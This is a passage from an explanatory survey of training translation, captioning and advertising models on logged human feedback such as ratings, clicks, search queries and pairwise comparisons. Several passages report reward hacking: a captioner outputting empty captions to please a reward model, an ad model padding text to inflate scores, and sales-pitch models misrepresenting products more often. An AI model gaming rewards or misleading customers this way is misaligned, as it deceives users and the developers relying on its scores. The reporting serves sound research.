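new θ = θ + γ × (p(c) / q(c)) × (r − b) × ∇ log p(c)

Here *r* is the rating of caption *c*, and *b* is the average rating in the collection. p(c) is the probability the captioner gives the caption, and q(c) is the probability of drawing it from the collection. The ratio p(c)/q(c) corrects for drawing the caption from the collection instead of from the captioner. It also gives captions that the captioner would almost never write little effect on training.

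Subtracting the average reward is an alternative to reweighting for solving the storm and candle problem. If the average is 0.5, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.4 and −0.4, so training makes the good output more probable and the bad one less probable. To keep the captioner from overfitting the ratings, half of each training batch was ordinary web captions, used for supervised training.

Seo and colleagues compared this captioner with the original one and with three alternatives. For two of these, they added either the 72,000 captions rated at least 0.5 or the 51,000 rated at least 0.7 to the supervised training data. For the third, they trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to score new captions sampled from the captioner.

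The test used 1,000 new images and different raters from those who supplied the training ratings. Six people judged whether each caption was good.

| Captioner | "Good" judgements |
|---|---|
| Without ratings | 66.23% |
| Captions rated 0.5 or higher added | 66.68% |
| Captions rated 0.7 or higher added | 65.83% |
| Reward model | 65.97% |
| Stored ratings as rewards | 68.42% |

Only the captioner that learned directly from the stored ratings improved by more than the margin of error, gaining 2.19 percentage points. Adding good captions to the supervised data had little effect, probably because the captioner already assigned them high probability, as they came from earlier systems trained on the same web captions. More than half of the captions from the two systems trained with these additions were identical to the original captioner's. Under 16 percent were identical for the system that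 learned from ratings, which could also learn what to avoid.

Three professional raters then compared its captions with the original captioner's, without knowing which was which. They scored each pair from −1 to 1, with 0.5 meaning "slightly better". The new captions averaged 0.075 for informativeness, 0.059 for correctness and 0.017 for fluency. An average of 0.075 would result if raters called the new caption slightly better in 15 percent of judgements and equal in the rest. The improvement was modest but appeared in all three qualities, even though the ratings used for training had covered only whether a caption was good. The new captioner often dropped details that could not be determined from the picture, such as that a race was a half marathon.

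The reward model failed badly when the researchers gave its predictions more weight. The captioner ended up producing the same output for every image, such as an empty caption or a single full stop, and the reward model predicted ratings above 0.9 for these outputs. Its training data contained only reasonably well-formed captions, so it included no examples of empty captions with low ratings. On ordinary test captions, the reward model's predictions correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings.

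Two differences may explain why an inaccurate reward model helped in the translation experiments but not here. The translation system chose from a list of candidates it had assembled from known phrases, and its objective used logged rewards to correct the reward model's predictions. The captioner could write anything, including captions unlike any that people had rated, and nothing corrected the predictions for those captions. Seo and colleagues did not test combining stored ratings with a reward model, and they say their conclusion in favour of stored ratings may not be definitive.

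Other captioning researchers still prefer predicted feedback, because they don't have to collect new judgements for every use. *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025) trains a model to imitate how people rewrite captions, and applies that model when the captioning system produces captions instead of during its training.

### Obstacles in real logs

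Unlike the map users and caption raters, customers have not agreed to give careful judgements, and Kreutzer and colleagues describe several obstacles to learning from their feedback.

Even a large log covers very little of what a system could produce, and asking for more ratings would annoy people. A service can use implicit feedback instead. For example, it can treat a user's correction as a sign of a bad translation, and treat a translation that the user copies or shares unchanged as a good one. These signals are noisy because people also correct acceptable translations to suit their taste.

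Even deliberate ratings can be too inconsistent to learn from, and the methods that worked in simulation failed on star ratings from eBay's shoppers. Kreutzer and colleagues thought that training a reward model first was promising. In one translation experiment, this took only a few hundred ratings. They cautioned that nobody had yet measured how much noise such a model removes or how much bias it adds.

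## Star ratings and searches on eBay

eBay, an online marketplace, translates product titles so that people can buy from sellers who write in another language. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, found that a new translation system increased exports on a large platform by 10.9 percent. An earlier version, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the increase at 17.5 percent, identified the platform as eBay.

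eBay also asked shoppers to rate its translations. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to train a network on these ratings and on shoppers' searches. They called the project the first real-world application of such methods to neural translation, since earlier experiments had used simulated feedback. Kreutzer did the work as an intern at eBay.

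### What shoppers rated

When shoppers on eBay's Spanish site moved the mouse over a translated title, they could see the English original and a row of five stars for rating the translation. eBay did not explain what each number of stars meant. The researchers had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, so the researchers averaged the ratings for each title. More than half of the titles, 40,064, had an average of five stars.

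Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again to test whether the stars reflected translation quality. Unlike the shoppers, they had written instructions for each rating, but they still agreed poorly with one another. Their kappa was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This version of kappa treats four stars against five as a full disagreement, just like one star against five, so the annotators may have been closer than the figure suggests. However, their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' ratings either (−0.05).

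Three other annotators had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 shoppers' ratings. They agreed with each other moderately (kappa of 0.45), and the majority accepted 42.3 percent of the ratings. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The researchers had balanced this sample, but high ratings dominated the full collection, so the annotators would probably have accepted a larger share of it.

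One disputed title, "BEAN BUSH THREE COLOURS: YELLOW BERGGOLD, PURPLE KING AND GREEN TOP CROP", was translated as "Bean Bush tres colores: Amarillo Berggold, púrpura y verde Top Crop King". Shoppers gave the translation an average rating of 1.0, and the annotators gave it 4.66. The translation may have deserved a low rating, because it leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" from the purple beans to the green ones. But Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the photograph, the product itself and general satisfaction with the purchase may also have influenced shoppers, and they could not rule out deliberately false ratings. They also could not tell whether a shopper was judging how natural the Spanish sounded or how faithful it was to the English.

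### Training on the stars

The researchers started with a network trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs, none of them product titles, from public sources such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles. They then trained it on the logged translations and their average ratings, using the reweighted objective designed for logs of top-ranked outputs and subtracting the average reward as a baseline.

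As a check, they shuffled the ratings among the translations and trained the network again. They also repeated the experiment with simulated feedback, replacing the stars with BLEU scores for a similar number of titles that had reference translations. The table shows BLEU scores on 1,000 test titles.

| Training | Shoppers' stars | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Logged feedback | 28.19 | 30.19 |
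| Logged feedback, shuffled | 28.19 | 28.20 |
| Logged feedback with a reward model | 28.41 | 31.11 |

Shuffling the stars made no difference to the result, so the network had learned nothing useful from them. Shuffling the simulated feedback removed the whole gain, which shows that the method could learn from accurate scores. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up study, attributes the failure to the unreliability of the stars. This is the most likely explanation, although the translations being rated also differed. The simulated scores were for the network's own translations, while the shoppers had rated those from eBay's existing system.

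Training a reward model did not solve the problems with the star ratings. On titles held back from training, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the shoppers' ratings, compared with 0.88 for a model that predicted BLEU, and its typical error was about 1.6 stars. The researchers explain that a model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict values near the average, which works badly when so many ratings are at the top of the scale.

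Training with this reward model raised the average predicted rating by 1.49 points on a scale of 100, but the reward model greatly overrated translations with serious errors. BLEU stayed almost the same, while the translation edit rate, which measures how much editing a translation needs to match the reference, worsened from 57.58 to 64.25.

### Copying the old system's translations

Kreutzer and colleagues then treated the logged translations as reference translations. They combined supervised training with minimum risk training, which rewarded new translations for resembling the logged one. If the stars helped identify good examples, training only on the five-star translations should have worked better than training on a random selection of the same size.

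| Logged translations used for training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 28.38 |
| All 69,412 | 34.47 |
| Those with five stars | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

The differences between the three trained networks were not statistically significant. The improvement of about six points came from exposure to product titles and eBay's translations of them, with no measurable contribution from the star ratings. Without the shuffled ratings and random selection for comparison, the improvement could easily have been attributed to the shoppers' ratings.

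The new network was also copying a system eBay already had. It reached about the same BLEU score as a network trained in the same way on reference translations, so the copied translations were evidently good training data. But the BLEU comparison with a network that had never seen product titles does not show that the new network translated better than eBay's existing system.

### What a click can show

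Search engines had long used implicit feedback, which is inferred from what people do rather than from ratings they choose to give. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) note in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* that it costs little to collect, accumulates in large quantities and places no burden on the user. But a click is harder to interpret than a rating, because its meaning depends on what else the person saw.

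Joachims and colleagues recorded students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first much more. In a second study, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some students. The average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, whereas on a page of ten it would have moved to about 8.3 if students had clicked the same results as before. Students given the reversed order looked further down the page and clicked less often, but they also trusted results that appeared near the top. The researchers concluded that a click is a poor measure of a result's relevance but can show reasonably well which of the results a person looked at was preferable.

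A click on an eBay title has similar problems. The shopper may have clicked because of the price or the photograph, so the click may reveal little about the translation. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore used clicks only to choose which titles to train on, and took the reward from the shopper's search terms.

### A reward from the shopper's search words

When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the query, the original title and its translation. The researchers removed cases where the query was the same in both languages or the English title contained hardly any of the translated query's words. This left 164,065 examples, about 15 percent of the original collection.

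They measured each translation by its query recall, the share of the shopper's query words that it contained. One shopper typed "candado bicicleta" ("bicycle lock") and clicked a product whose translated title contained *bicicleta* but used *cerradura*, a more general word for a lock, instead of *candado*. Its query recall was therefore 0.5. A translation with both query words would have scored 1.

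The researchers first used only the 61,965 translations that contained every query word. As with the star ratings, this filter gave no significant improvement over using all the logged translations.

Rewarding individual words worked better. A word in a new translation earned 1 if it matched a query word and 0 otherwise. To allow for typing errors and different word endings, words that differed by only a few letters also counted as matches. This was very lenient for short words, since any two-letter word would match any other. As with the part-by-part feedback on map questions, the reward could reinforce *bicicleta* without reinforcing an unrelated word in the same title.

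The researchers combined this reward with supervised training on the logged translations, because otherwise the network would have learned to produce only query words. The table shows BLEU on the same 1,000 test titles as before and query recall on a separate set of 2,000 titles.

| System | BLEU | Query recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network before training on titles | 28.38 | 45.96 |
| Trained on the search log, without the query reward | 34.39 | 63.21 |
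| Trained on the search log, with the query reward | 34.52 | 68.12 |
| eBay's existing system | – | 65.33 |

Query recall rose by about 22 points in all, although the paper's text gives the gain as 12. More than three quarters of the increase came from training on the logged translations alone. The fairest test of the reward compares the two networks trained on the search log. In that comparison, the reward added 4.91 points of recall and 0.13 points of BLEU, and reduced the translation edit rate from 47.94 to 46.91. The BLEU difference was statistically significant but tiny. The recall result is more encouraging because the network trained with the reward also scored 2.79 points higher than the system whose translations it had copied.

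### What the search reward leaves out

The search reward has two advantages over a star rating. The shopper types the query before seeing the product, so neither the photograph nor disappointment with the purchase can influence the query. The query also contains Spanish words that a real customer uses for the product. That makes it more like a small fragment of a reference translation than a rating, which may be why the network could learn from it.

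But the reward is for matching the shopper's vocabulary, not for translating correctly. *Cerradura* gets no reward even when it is an acceptable word for a lock, and neither does any other word that shoppers do not search for, however important it is to the meaning. A preference for *candado* may still be useful to eBay, because shoppers can recognise a product more easily when its title contains the word they typed.

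The researchers' examples show both effects. For a drill attachment, the network with the query reward correctly chose *taladro* and *accesorio*, where the original network had *perforadora* and *adjuntos*. For a set of make-up brushes, it learned the shoppers' word *brochas*, but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as *fundación*, a charitable foundation. In a title about shoe boxes for men and women, it picked up *para* ("for") from the query but omitted the mention of women.

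High recall would not reveal these mistakes, and the measure used to test the network was closely related to its reward. BLEU provided a separate check, but Kreutzer and colleagues did not measure whether shoppers found more products or ask people to compare the final translations. They planned to update eBay's system regularly with batches of data on user behaviour.

### Training an advertising writer on clicks

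Meta later used clicks much more directly. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Advertisers can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of each ad. A 2023 survey, *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, had already described reinforcement learning as widely used to train models on ad performance, and Meta's contribution was a large test with real advertisers.

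The feedback came from advertisers who had already written several versions of the same ad. Each pair had the same image, title and targeting criteria, and only the main text differed. The version with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, counted as better. Every version had at least 2,000 views. This produced about 7 million pairwise comparisons, all of human-written text.

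Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model to give the better version of each pair a higher score. It converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead gives 0.73. The researchers also tried predicting click-through rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

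On new pairs, the reward model picked the better version only about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The task is hard partly because clicks are rare. If two versions have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 percent and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will get more clicks about 36 percent of the time. Facebook's delivery system also decides who sees each version, so some differences may reflect the audience rather than the text.

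The researchers then trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the model. Training maximised

score − β × distance from the starting model − α × length

The distance term penalises large changes in the model's word probabilities, and the length term counteracts the model's tendency to write longer and longer ads. The numbers β and α set the strength of each penalty.

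Even with these penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising after the ads had begun to include irrelevant or repetitive text. The language model was exploiting errors in the reward model, much as the image captioner had with empty captions. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version of the language model.

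### The field test

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected ads. Both models started from the same 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. For each advertiser, the researchers counted views and clicks on all ads created during the test that ran in Facebook's mobile feed and were meant to prompt an immediate action, such as a purchase. This included ads whose text the advertiser had written without help.

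| Result | Imitation model | AdLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | About 3.1% | About 3.3% |
| Versions of ads created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 |

Jiang and colleagues estimated a relative increase of 6.7 percent after adjusting for differences between advertisers, such as their earlier click-through rates. The estimate is uncertain, as its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 1 percent to about 13 percent. A comparison without these adjustments gave a larger difference, 3.04 against 3.44 percent. Views per advertiser did not change significantly, while clicks rose.

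This is much stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the eBay experiment, because the test measured what real customers did after the model was trained. It also shows that a weak reward model can be useful when trained on millions of comparisons. But better wording may not explain the whole increase. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads, though not more ads, which gave Facebook's delivery system more versions from which to select the most effective. All the researchers were current or former Meta employees.

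### When clicks and quality diverge

Advertisers usually want purchases rather than clicks. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to provide a stable signal, and they did not report whether sales increased. They also noted that effective ads may be less creative and that AdLlama's training did not reward it for following an advertiser's instructions about tone.

A click also doesn't show whether an ad is honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models on the choices of simulated customers, who compared pairs of sales pitches for the same product. After training, one model's pitches won about 56 percent of comparisons with its original pitches, and a test with people gave almost the same result. But the share of its pitches that another language model judged to misrepresent the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. For a second model, that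 share rose from 0.91 to 1.27 percent, although its pitches hardly became more persuasive. These are small changes from a simulation, but a reward based only on customers' choices does nothing to prevent them.

Other kinds of implicit feedback can be even easier to exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot to attract "Love" reactions. These reactions rose by up to 28 percent, but too much training on them could make the chatbot repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

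Developers of advertising systems have begun to combine commercial rewards with other checks. In experiments with *RELATE* (2026), a reward for predicted clicks and purchases improved the business measures but made the ads less varied and lowered their scores for meaning. Adding a separate reward for variety restored some of what was lost. *Interactor* (2026) combines a model of users' clicks with a language model that checks whether an ad agrees with the page it links to. The language model's checks matched human judgements on more than 80 percent of 200 examples.

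## Star ratings compared with pairwise choices

eBay's star ratings had proved too unreliable to train on, so Heidelberg researchers looked for better ways to collect feedback. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler asked some students to rate translations on five points and others to choose between two translations. Many researchers believed that people choose more consistently than they rate. Riezler, of Heidelberg University, later complained that they often repeated this claim without any empirical evidence.

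### The rating study

The researchers translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems, one trained only on general text and one also trained on TED talks. They picked 400 pairs of translations that were about equally long but had very different automatic scores. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Fourteen students saw the same translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All the students were fluent in German and English, and none saw a reference translation. To test consistency, the researchers showed 100 of the pairs twice in the pairwise task, and the 200 translations in those pairs twice in the rating task.

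They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For numerical ratings, the disagreement between two ratings is the square of their difference. The observed disagreement is the average over pairs of ratings of the same translation, and the expected disagreement is the average over all pairs of ratings, regardless of translation. Alpha is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It can also be negative.

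Suppose one rater gives four translations 5, 4, 4 and 3 points, and a harsher rater gives them 3, 2, 2 and 1. The two always differ by 2 points, so the observed disagreement is 2², or 4. The average squared difference between any two of the eight ratings is 3.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/3.43, or −0.17, even though the raters put the translations in the same order.

Standardising the ratings removes this problem by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings and dividing the result by their standard deviation. Both raters' scores become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and alpha rises to 1. Such differences between raters are common. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Comparisons have no equivalent correction, although some people may choose "no preference" more readily than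 others.

The table shows the students' agreement with one another and their consistency with their own earlier answers, both measured by alpha.

| Judgements | Agreement between raters | Consistency with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Standardised ratings, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |
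| Standardised ratings, most disputed items removed | 0.324 | 0.385 |
| Comparisons, most disputed items removed | 0.352 | 0.572 |

Before any correction, students agreed with each other about equally well in the two tasks. They were more consistent with themselves in comparisons, but the difference was not significant, and a study with 30 participants could easily miss a real difference.

Ratings looked best when the researchers dropped inconsistent raters, which raised agreement to 0.506 for ratings and 0.391 for comparisons. But they used a different cut-off for each task, and only five people remained in the comparison group. When they instead removed the most disputed items, keeping at least 70 percent of the items, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons. The study gives good reason to doubt that comparisons are always more reliable, but only weak evidence that ratings are better.

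The students found comparisons slightly easier, scoring them 5.69 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), against 4.8 for ratings. Those who rated single translations struggled to weigh different kinds of errors against each other. For example, they disagreed strongly about a fluent translation that left out the second of two German sentences. Those who compared translations had trouble when the two were alike or similarly bad. They all preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but split almost evenly between two versions of a sentence that differed mainly in whether a pension plan offered "something" or "anything" between two and 59 funds.

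Low agreement between individuals matters less if many people rate the same translation. The Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of averages, gives a reliability of about 0.86 for the average of 16 raters when agreement between single raters is 0.28. But most of the titles on eBay had a rating from only one shopper. If all 16 students finished the task, the Heidelberg method took 16,000 ratings, including repeats, to cover 800 translations. Standardising also needs many ratings from each person, which a website may not have.

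### Two ways to train a reward model

The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons. Both were neural networks that took a German sentence and its translation as input and produced a score.

For the first model, they standardised the ratings, averaged them across raters and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between the rescaled rating and the model's prediction. If a translation's rescaled rating is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.5, the squared difference is 0.04, and training raises the prediction.

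The second model used the formula that Meta later applied to pairs of advertisements. Bradley and Terry published this formula, now called the Bradley–Terry model, in 1952. Another way to write it is:

probability that A wins = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Suppose the model gives translation A a score of 0.8 and translation B a score of 0.3. The exponentials of these scores are 2.23 and 1.35, and dividing 2.23 by their sum gives a predicted probability of 0.62 that A is chosen. If 10 of the 14 students chose A, the observed share is 0.71, so training widens the gap between the scores from 0.5 towards 0.92, where the formula gives 0.71 and the error is smallest.

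Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 5.8 and 5.3 would also give 0.62. A comparison shows which translation is better, but not whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

Since 800 translations were too few to train either network well, the researchers added 90,000 more, nine for each of 10,000 sentences of general text, and scored them automatically with BLEU. About four fifths of the training batches came from this material, and the rest came from the students' judgements.

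The researchers tested the reward models by comparing the models' scores for 1,314 new translations with the translation edit rate. A good reward model should give high scores to translations that need little editing, so its scores should have a strong negative correlation with the edit rate.

| Reward model | Trained on simulated judgements | Trained on students' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | −0.26 | −0.22 |
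| Comparisons | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Both correlations were weak, but the model trained on ratings did better. Using only the most consistent raters improved its correlation slightly, to −0.23, and made the comparison model slightly worse.

The comparison model did just as badly with simulated judgements, so the students' judgements may not explain its poor result. One possible cause is that the researchers simulated preferences by putting pairs of BLEU scores between 0 and 1 into the Bradley–Terry formula, which produced only weak preferences. Even a perfect translation beats a worthless one with a probability of only 0.73, and a translation with a score of 0.5 beats one with 0.3 with a probability of 0.55. The test also favoured ratings, because it ranked translations of different sentences together, while the comparisons had only been between translations of the same sentence.

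### Effect on the translation system

The researchers then used the reward models to adapt the general translation system to TED talks. For each German sentence, the system sampled five translations, the reward model scored them, and a policy gradient update changed their probabilities. The researchers kept the sampling close to the system's most probable choices because the reward model was unlikely to score unusual translations accurately.

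They also trained a system directly on the log of 800 judged translations, without a reward model. The table shows BLEU on 6,750 test sentences.

| Source of the reward | Simulated judgements | Students' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| No training on rewards | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Log of 800 ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
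| A new score for every sampled translation | 32.5 | – |

The ratings model raised BLEU by 1.1 points, significantly more than the comparison model did. Training it on ratings from only the eight most consistent raters made no difference. With reference translations for the TED talks, the system could have gained up to 7 points.

The log alone added only half a point. Some of that gain may not have come from the ratings, because half of the logged translations came from the system already trained on TED talks, and the eBay experiment showed that a system can improve by copying a better one. The researchers did not repeat their earlier check of shuffling the ratings.

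Human judgements produced almost the same improvement as simulated ones, which is encouraging after the failure on eBay. But both versions of each reward model also learned from the 90,000 automatic scores. The researchers did not test a reward model trained on those scores alone, so it is unclear how much of the 1.1 points came from the students. They also evaluated the final systems only with automatic metrics, so the results don't show whether people preferred the new translations.

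### Highlighting good passages

A rating of a whole sentence doesn't show which words are wrong. In *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov of eBay proposed asking users to highlight a correct passage instead, which they thought would be more intuitive than giving a number. In training, each highlighted word has a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0, as in the part-by-part feedback on map questions.

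The researchers had no highlights from people, so they simulated them by finding the longest run of words that a translation shared with its reference. They started with systems trained on other kinds of text and adapted them to news or eBay products.

| Training on the new text | German–English news, BLEU | English–Spanish products, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| System's own translations, no feedback | 31.4 | 35.6 |
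| Best feedback on whole sentences | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Highlighted passages | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Reference translations | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Highlights were better than feedback on whole sentences by 0.7 points for German and 2.6 for Spanish. One reason is that a correct phrase from one sentence can help the system translate others. The German word *vorüber*, meaning "over", occurred nine times in the feedback data, and the original system had translated it correctly three times. Highlighting passages such as "is over" taught the system to translate "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is over". A system trained on its own translations without feedback produced "The crisis is above all".

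Petrushkov and colleagues also tested what would happen if users made mistakes. Leaving a quarter of the correct words unhighlighted had little effect. But when a quarter of the highlighted words were wrong, the advantage over training without feedback fell to 0.1 points for German and 1.6 for Spanish, and it disappeared when half were wrong.

### Marking errors

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) reports the first user study of learning from marked errors. Ten participants, most of them students of translation or interpreting, checked German translations of English TED talks. They marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and could choose either method for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

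In training, each unmarked word had a weight of 0.5 and each marked word a weight of −0.5. The negative weight makes errors less probable, whereas a weight of 0 would ignore them.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 |
| 1,042 sentences with marked errors | 24.6 |
| The same, with weights of 1 and 0 | 24.4 |
| The same, with words marked at random | 24.1 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 24.6 |
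| A fifth of the corrected sentences | 24.1 |

Marking produced the same gain as correcting for much less work. Training on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all the markings, did not raise BLEU significantly. Human markings were also significantly more useful than random ones, which had not been true of the eBay stars.

Exactly which words were marked may have mattered less than these results suggest. When Kreutzer and colleagues gave all the words in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of marked words, BLEU still reached 24.5. Participants also agreed poorly about how much of a sentence was wrong, with an alpha of 0.201 for markings and 0.542 for corrections.

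The methods differ partly because people who can rewrite a sentence tend to do so. Participants left about a quarter of the translations unmarked when marking errors, but left only three unchanged when correcting. However, they had no way to mark a missing word or wrong word order. When they could choose, they chose marking for 61.9 percent of sentences, although six of the ten said they generally preferred correcting.

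Three bilingual raters then compared a sample of the new translations with the original system's. They judged the system trained on markings better in 43 percent of cases and worse in 36 percent. For the system trained on corrections, the figures were 49 and 35 percent. These margins are narrow, but they suggest that the translations improved in quality and not only in BLEU score.

Error marking has since become part of professional evaluation. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) asked people to mark errors in a translation as minor or major, then score the translation from 0 to 100. This was faster than classifying every error by type and did not require specially trained experts. The scores ranked 94.9 percent of pairs of translation systems in the same order as an earlier expert evaluation.

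A similar method works for language models. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people choose the better of two answers and highlight what they liked and disliked in each. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, only 9 percent longer than choosing alone, probably because reading the long answers took most of the time. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one by one, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the previous one.

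When people compared the results, this model had an Elo rating of 1634 (a score calculated from wins and losses), while a model trained on ordinary choices had 1465. The difference implies that the first model would win about 73 percent of direct comparisons, but the confidence interval runs from 51 to 81 percent. As in the translation study, people rarely marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues regarded this as useful variety, since nobody had to mark every good and bad point.

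### Newer evidence on ratings and comparisons

Professional translators also disagree a lot when they compare good translations. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professionals judge the same translations in three ways. The researchers chose pairs of systems of similar quality, which made the task difficult. The table gives the agreement between judges as Krippendorff's alpha.

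| Task | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose between two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Seeing two translations together helped most when the professionals also marked errors. Choosing between them without marking errors increased agreement only slightly, but cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. The professionals did the single-translation task in 2023 and the paired tasks in 2024, so some of the difference may have other causes.

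In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA compared the two kinds of reward model more directly, for chatbots. They asked annotators to rate two answers to the same prompt and then say which was better, and by how much. They trained models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The ratings model was right 93.0 percent of the time, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the preferences was right 91.5 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model reached 92.7 percent when strong preferences counted for more in training.

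Wang and colleagues got the best results by combining ratings with pairwise choices. A model trained first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons scored 93.7 percent, and a further adjustment raised this to 94.1. Comparisons added information because a five-point scale is coarse. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

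An ordinary pairwise comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no training method can always find the model a person likes best from such comparisons alone. Suppose model A answers a medical question better and model B answers a question about style better. Someone who cares most about medical accuracy prefers A, and someone who cares most about style prefers B. If both people agree on which answer is better for each question, their comparisons are identical, so a training method cannot tell which model each person prefers.

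Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected 25,000 amounts, and people reported that each took 6 to 10 percent longer than a simple choice. In a small test where two models differed on only three prompts, using the amounts led to the model a person preferred 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for choices alone. In ordinary training, the share of cases in which the model favoured the preferred answer hardly changed, at 51.6 percent compared with 51.1. When cases with larger amounts counted for more, the share rose from 52.8 to 56.7 percent. Nobody had to pay, so the amounts may be inflated.

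People's judgments also depend on the format and vary over time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings of the same answers led to different preferences in about 60 percent of cases, partly because people often declared a tie in one format but not the other. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language model answers after three days and chose the same answer 68 percent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (73.9 percent) than "slightly better" (58.6 percent).

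Neither format is clearly better when language models act as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that a model had rejected and made them more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed about 35 percent of the model's pairwise choices, but only 9 percent of the preferences implied by its separate scores. But in *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, models scored answers more accurately when they saw two side by side. Comparing answers can make real differences easier to notice, but can also draw attention to irrelevant ones.

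Filtering out inconsistent people, which greatly raised agreement in the Heidelberg study, can also change what a system learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data on harmful content. This reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' errors tended in one direction, so they had not cancelled out.

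## The dispute over whether reinforcement learning improves translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether translation systems trained on rewards improve because the rewards teach them which translations are good. They suspected that much of the improvement came from networks growing more confident in words they already preferred, which could happen whatever the rewards were. Their experiments used BLEU as the reward, but the same doubt applies to training on people's ratings.

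### Growing more confident without useful rewards

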